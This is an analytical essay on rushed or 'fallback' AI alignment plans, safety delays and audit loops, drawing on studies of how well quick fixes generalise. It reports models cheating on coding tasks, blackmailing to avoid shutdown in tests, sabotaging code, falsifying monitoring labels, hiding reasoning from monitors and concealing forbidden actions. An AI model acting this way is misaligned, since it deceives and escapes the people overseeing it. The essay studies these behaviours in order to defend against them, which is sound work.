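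Waiting periods need similar checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could secretly run its new model on unmonitored chips. Rivals therefore can't fully rely on Anthropic's 14-day promise until someone accounts for all of the company's computing power.

The two methods can be combined. IFP, an American policy institute, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company that crosses one would get incentives to move resources from that research to safety work or to new uses for existing AI. This avoids slowing anyone down before there is a specific danger, but it depends on noticing promptly when a company crosses a threshold. METR and Anthropic, for example, could not agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated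 research.

None of these rules covers what to do when a rival gets close. A government that capped research at 15 percent would also need to decide how small the lead must get before it loosens the cap, and who would measure the lead.

### Whether the time produces safety

Amodei wants to use the six weeks mainly to secure the next model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no specific security incident or concern had led to the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

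Six weeks is enough to fix particular security weaknesses but not to build protection against a determined state. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, argues that the leading companies are not on course for that level, and Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need to pause for years to reach it. Outsiders could still test for smaller gains. Westover cites an October report that researchers from a security start-up had got inside Anthropic. If equally skilled attackers tried again in January and failed, that would be good evidence that the time had helped.

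Progress on alignment is harder to see. The 100 or more people who change teams will need time to learn their new work. If that takes four weeks, each will have only two productive weeks during the six-week delay, although the benefit will grow if they stay after January.

A lower rate of misbehaviour on familiar tests would be weak evidence, because the model may have learned to pass those tests. Improvement on tests the alignment staff had never seen, and in ordinary use, would be stronger evidence. Rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, evaluators need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and a model that behaves well only while it is being watched could pass them all.

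Anthropic itself will decide in January whether it is satisfied. It could make that decision easier to check by telling its embedded evaluators beforehand which weaknesses it must fix and which results would extend the delay. It would also need to decide what to do if the model failed the tests when a rival was only weeks behind. Waiting longer would then use up the reserve, and the company would need an alignment method it could apply in the time left.

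## The case for and against quick fallback approaches

A developer with only weeks left has to align its system using existing techniques. It can run its usual training, test the result as well as time allows, and fix the problems it finds. It can't wait for a theory that explains when the training works, so it can't say much about how the system will behave in situations nobody tested. A quick fallback may therefore fail without anyone noticing.

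Having a quick fallback method ready could prevent a catastrophe in a race that nobody managed to stop. It could also persuade managers that the race was safe enough to join. Which effect is larger depends on how well quick methods work, and researchers have learned a lot about that since 2025.

### Early ideas and current proposals

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes an approach called Hail Mary, after the long pass that a losing American football team throws as a last resort. Programmers who had run out of time to give an AI good values would instead tell it to work out what other superintelligences, perhaps elsewhere in the universe, would want it to do, though nobody could test whether its answer was right.

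In a later online debate, people imagined a researcher who discovers that she has built a human-level AI and that her careless chief executive will run a much larger version within 24 hours. Several participants said she should stop it from running. One proposed a technical approach in which she would criticise the AI's answers in plain language, have it write improved ones, train it on the best, and repeat. A good programmer might set this up in under an hour, but nobody had tried it as a way of giving an AI good values. Another participant thought it almost worthless to prepare for a 24-hour emergency, because a warning of months or years was much more likely and preparation could achieve more in that time.

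More recent proposals do assume a delay of months. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, asked what to tell an AI company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He thinks the company must at least keep its model weights secure. It must also make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, is not scheming successfully, since the company will rely on that AI to align its successors.

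Hobbhahn's top priorities are security, better tests, a much deeper understanding of why models scheme, and close monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning. To keep that reasoning readable, he would accept doubling the cost of running a model for ordinary uses and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high. Companies can also limit what an untrusted model can do, so that it causes less harm if it is misaligned. He ranks better alignment training and fundamental research second, and considers fundamental research too risky a bet when time is short.

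He says the plan has "almost no theoretical grounding" and compares it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes. He also says it is inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning. One reader added that the plan assumes governments will not step in. A plan that relied on governments would put more effort into showing officials the dangers and preparing for emergencies.

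In a hurried handoff, a company gives safety research to its AI systems before it has good evidence that they are trustworthy. According to Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C, a handoff can work only if the first AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each generation of successors better than the last in all three respects. If each generation halves the flaws it inherits, about 3 percent of them remain after five generations, but if each makes them half as large again, they grow almost eightfold. A small difference in the first AIs could therefore decide the outcome, and a company in a hurry would have trouble measuring it. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* allows for a recovery phase after the handoff, in which human researchers might still discover that the handoff was a mistake and reverse it. The faster the AIs improve their successors, the shorter this phase will be.

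### The bumpers loop

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a quick method in more detail. The name comes from the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The method is for early AGI, which would match human experts in some important fields without being much more intelligent than people. It has seven steps:

1. The company starts with a model that has finished pretraining.
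2. It trains the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using existing techniques such as human ratings of its answers.
3. At several points during this training, staff audit the model in many ways at once. They examine its internal activity, for example, and prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
4. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, staff quickly look for the approximate cause. They might read training logs, test earlier versions of the model, or trace the behaviour to particular training data.
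5. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and try again.
6. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as best they can why alignment seems so hard.
7. The company deploys the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends staff back to step 4.

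Anthropic used part of this loop on Claude 3.7. Audits of partly trained versions showed the model cheating on programming tasks to get higher scores, and changing the training partly solved the problem.

The method depends on detecting dangerous misalignment with known techniques before it does irreversible harm. It also assumes that existing training can produce an aligned model but may not, and that nobody will soon understand alignment well enough to predict which attempts will succeed. Anthropic expects about six audits together, each developed as seriously as a commercial product, to catch any plausible early AGI that is dangerously misaligned, though it doesn't expect any single audit to be reliable. Staff can test the audits by building a misaligned model that is as hard to catch as they can make it. If the model passes, the audits are inadequate, but catching it is only mildly reassuring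 because models can be misaligned in many other ways.

A model that passes an audit is more likely to be misaligned if alignment is hard. Suppose a developer thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 30 percent of attempts produce a misaligned model, or hard, in which case 99 percent do. Its audits catch 90 percent of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If the first model passes, it has a 15 percent chance of being misaligned. If three models fail and the fourth passes, the fourth has a 77 percent chance of being misaligned, because three failures in a row are strong evidence that alignment is hard.

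This calculation assumes that the developer learns nothing between attempts. A developer that finds and removes the real cause of each failure will do better, while one that adjusts the training until the alarms stop will do worse, because it is selecting for models that its audits miss. Anthropic thinks it plausible that a company with excellent, varied audits could retrain and re-audit thousands of times without weakening the audits much, but that a company with two or three audits could be fooled after a handful of attempts.

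The loop may also take a long time. Each rewind could discard much of an expensive training run, and Anthropic accepts that aligning even a human-level model might be enormously slow. Developers would then still need a government or a cooperative group of rivals to give them time. The approach also stops working at some level of capability, because an AI that understood safety research much better than people do might find ways past the audits that no human tester had thought of.

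### Reasons to prepare a fallback

A company with a careless rival may have no better option than a quick fallback approach. In a 2023 talk about how to align powerful AI if it arrived soon, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, imagined a company that expected someone else's AI to cause a catastrophe unless it used its own. The company would train its model by ordinary methods and have other AIs help people judge the model's answers. It would also set up tests in which the model believed it had a real chance to seize power. If the company tested the model only when the model had no power, it might not find out how the model would use power until after handing it over.

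Shlegeris later estimated that if companies built transformative AI within ten years by a plan like this, there would be a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. That risk is worth accepting if a rival's system would carry a 40 percent risk and finishing first would prevent that system from doing harm, but not if the rival's system would carry a 15 percent risk. In the latter case, the company could drop out of the race and offer the rival its safety methods, which are more likely to help if they are quick to apply.

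The case for preparing a fallback early is stronger than the case for ever using it. A company loses little by having good audits that it turns out not to need urgently, but it can't develop six of them in the last month before a rival catches up. Security takes even longer. Hobbhahn thinks companies probably can't put in place everything needed to resist the most capable states within two or three years, and some of the measures that will matter most when AI automates research may take years to develop.

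Quick methods are also more likely to spread. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 41 percent. If only one company is willing to adopt a thorough method that removes 90 percent of its risk, the total falls to 35 percent. If the other four are instead willing to adopt a quick method that halves their risk, the total falls to 27 percent. If the careful company uses the thorough method and the others use the quick one, the total falls to 19 percent.

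A participant in the debate about the 24-hour emergency worried that developers with a fast, poor solution would not bother with a slow, good one. In this example, if the careful company also switched to the quick method, the total risk would rise from 19 to 23 percent, still much lower than if the quick method didn't exist. The greater danger is that careless companies will adopt the quick method in name only, since a company can easily announce that it audits its models and then ignore the findings.

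Shlegeris gives a more general reason for working on imperfect methods. He thinks a technical researcher's job is to help developers make the best of their situation, even if other people should have prevented it. Halving a 40 percent risk prevents as much expected harm as eliminating a 20 percent risk. But this is only a comparison between a fallback and a worse way of racing, and it can make people forget the alternatives to racing.

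### Reasons to worry about one

Shlegeris came to think he had made this mistake himself. When he published the talk, he wrote that he had been far too relaxed about a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover, which was "obviously" a massive risk and unacceptable for companies to impose on the world. He explained that this range had started to feel low because his own estimates used to be much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. Conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who works on safety standards for AI companies, changed his mind.

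He did not withdraw the plan, because he thought companies would probably do something even riskier. He concluded that it made sense only in exceptionally dire circumstances, and that a company facing them should put much of its effort into finding an alternative. He had also become more hopeful about coordination, and thought people should perhaps aim for a total risk of about 1 percent. Developers might reach that level by automating research over a decade instead of a year, and by finding much better arguments that their systems are safe.

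If a specialist can get used to a one-in-six chance of disaster, so can executives with money at stake. A fallback can make a race more likely, and whether it is still worth having depends on how much safer it makes the race. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a race, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent in a race without a fallback and 5 percent in an orderly slowdown. The total risk is then 19 percent. A fallback that cuts the risk in a race to 20 percent lowers the total unless it raises the chance of a race above 93 percent. A fallback that cuts the risk in a race only to 35 percent increases the total if it raises the chance of a race above 47 percent. The most dangerous fallback is therefore a weak one that people believe is strong, and anyone who publishes a fallback should state the remaining risk as plainly as Shlegeris did.

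Companies may also use a fallback when they don't need it, since a developer that wants to hurry has reason to exaggerate how close and careless its rivals are. The bumpers method allows this. Many warning signs are ambiguous, and Anthropic says that decisions about which ones to pursue must consider competition. A company should investigate more risks, and more deeply, if it has reasonable assurance that others aren't already taking much greater ones. This is sensible if rivals really are a threat, but a company that overestimates their carelessness will also ignore warnings about its own model.

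Another objection is that people who prepare for an emergency have less time for thorough work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have shifted their focus from fully understanding how models work to research that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Neither team made the change to prepare a fallback. Lindsey explains that recent models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. Still, if both teams have moved away from long-term work, fewer people are working towards the understanding that would make a fallback unnecessary.

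Vladimir_Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, replies that unfinished research can still be useful in a short race because it gives future AIs that do research a direction to pursue. Hobbhahn similarly suggests that people might write 100 project proposals now and have AIs carry them out later. Leaving work for AIs to finish reduces the conflict between quick and thorough research, but only if the AIs do it honestly, which the fallback is supposed to ensure. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much a given effort would achieve in it. By that standard, a fallback deserves some of a company's safety budget but not automatic priority.

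A quick fallback that hides misalignment can be worse than no fallback. Punishing a model whenever it schemes might stop the scheming or might teach it to scheme more discreetly, and Hobbhahn says researchers don't know enough about which training has which effect. A company with no fallback at least knows that its model may be misaligned, while one that trains away the visible signs of scheming may deploy a model it would otherwise have held back.

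### How well quick fixes carry over

Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from blackmailing people show how a fix can hide a problem. In 2025, Claude 4 models that faced shutdown in a fictional test sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Audits during training had already found such behaviour, so the bumpers worked in that respect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas the test let the model act by itself using software tools.

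The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved on three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
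| Examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training worked equally well on the three tests. The model trained to give advice also did better on separate automated audits, but training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic had used such training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations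 it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

The researchers first took the obvious step of training on cases like the test. A company with two weeks to spare would probably have done the same and stopped when the score reached 1 percent. The better method was also easy to get wrong. Before training, Claude made another pass to rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

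These results also support part of the case for fallbacks. The advice took about one twenty-eighth as much text as the test-like scenarios to achieve the same score, and other companies could prepare something similar. In other experiments, Anthropic trained models on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. But the researchers did most of these experiments on Anthropic's smaller models, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

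Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so it took the company about six months to go from a warning sign to a released model with a fix that carried over well. It could reuse that fix much faster now, but fixing a new kind of failure might take just as long.

Lindsey was more pessimistic in December 2026, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which some methods carried over well and others didn't. A company relying on a fallback can't tell from the test it trained on whether its method will carry over, and it may not have time to run other tests.

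In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026) report that another obvious fix, removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the training data, works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Gemini that sometimes resorted to blackmail in the same contrived test and was also confused about dates. Another AI, the teacher model, had written its training answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the questions did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the remaining data pass the behaviour on. Anthropic's description of the bumpers method suggests that, in easy cases, staff might correct a problem by removing a batch of bad training data. Staff could therefore delete every bad example they found and still train the same fault into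 the next version.

The most encouraging evidence for a hurried handoff comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on correcting ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the score to improve its next attempt. The best methods greatly reduced the faults, and they also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the best of the agents' methods.

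In each case, someone had already identified the fault and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because an objective score is harder to game than a human's judgement. An AI that takes over safety research would also have to find faults that nobody has described, and that work would be much harder to check. Anthropic adds that the simulated conversations are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Anthropic has also published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code or falsified labels used in monitoring AI. A company that handed over its safety research to models like these could not simply trust their reports.

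Models have also become better at reasoning without writing anything down. The bumpers method assumed that a misaligned model trying to evade the audits could not do much more of this silent reasoning than the models of the time. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Hobbhahn's main line of defence depends on readable reasoning too, and he had planned to rely more on containment if models stopped producing it. Companies can still examine a model's internal activity, but those methods need more work before they can replace reading what a model writes.

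The bumpers proposal also argued that alignment had "not yet failed badly". Since then, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. These incidents make it harder to assume that the next generation will be safe because the last one was. They don't prove that the audits are useless, since better ones might have caught the problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most models of the time pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

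### Conditions for using a fallback

On this evidence, quick methods can remove known faults with little effort, but a company in a hurry will struggle to tell whether a fault is gone or only hidden. That is a reason to prepare a fallback and to make it hard to use.

A narrow trigger would require independent tests showing that a rival could reach the dangerous capability before the thorough checks were finished, good evidence that the rival would deploy its system without comparable checks, and the rival's refusal of a joint slowdown that both sides could verify. Permission to use the fallback could lapse after 30 days unless all three conditions still held, so that the company would return to its thorough plan if the rival ran into trouble.

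The companies in the race shouldn't be the ones to confirm that the trigger has been met. A government testing agency could judge a rival's capabilities, and evaluators working inside a domestic rival could judge its caution. Nobody can do the same for a Chinese company, so some real emergencies would never be confirmed. An unconfirmed threat still should not be enough to switch to the quick plan, even though keeping the thorough plan would sometimes be a mistake. In the earlier example with two plans, rushing against a careful rival was worse than failing to rush against a careless one.

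A stopping rule has to limit the number of attempts, because each failure makes a later success less convincing. The company should also keep one good audit in reserve and run it only once, on the final model. In the earlier example, the model that passed after three failures had a 77 percent chance of being misaligned. If it then passed an independent audit that also catches 90 percent of misaligned models, the chance would fall to 25 percent, which is still far too high for a model that is about to take over safety research. A company could decide in advance to stop after two failures, or after any failure on the reserved audit, and to tell its government why. Hobbhahn thinks the most important part of a company's safety culture is that its leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause.

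Most of the money should go to work that the thorough plan also needs, such as audits, security, tests unlike anything in training, and training data that teaches a model the reasons for good behaviour. Rehearsing a hurried handoff is useful mainly in a race and deserves a much smaller budget. If the company has to stop while a rival is close behind, it can give the rival its audits and training data, and show its own government the record of its failed attempts.
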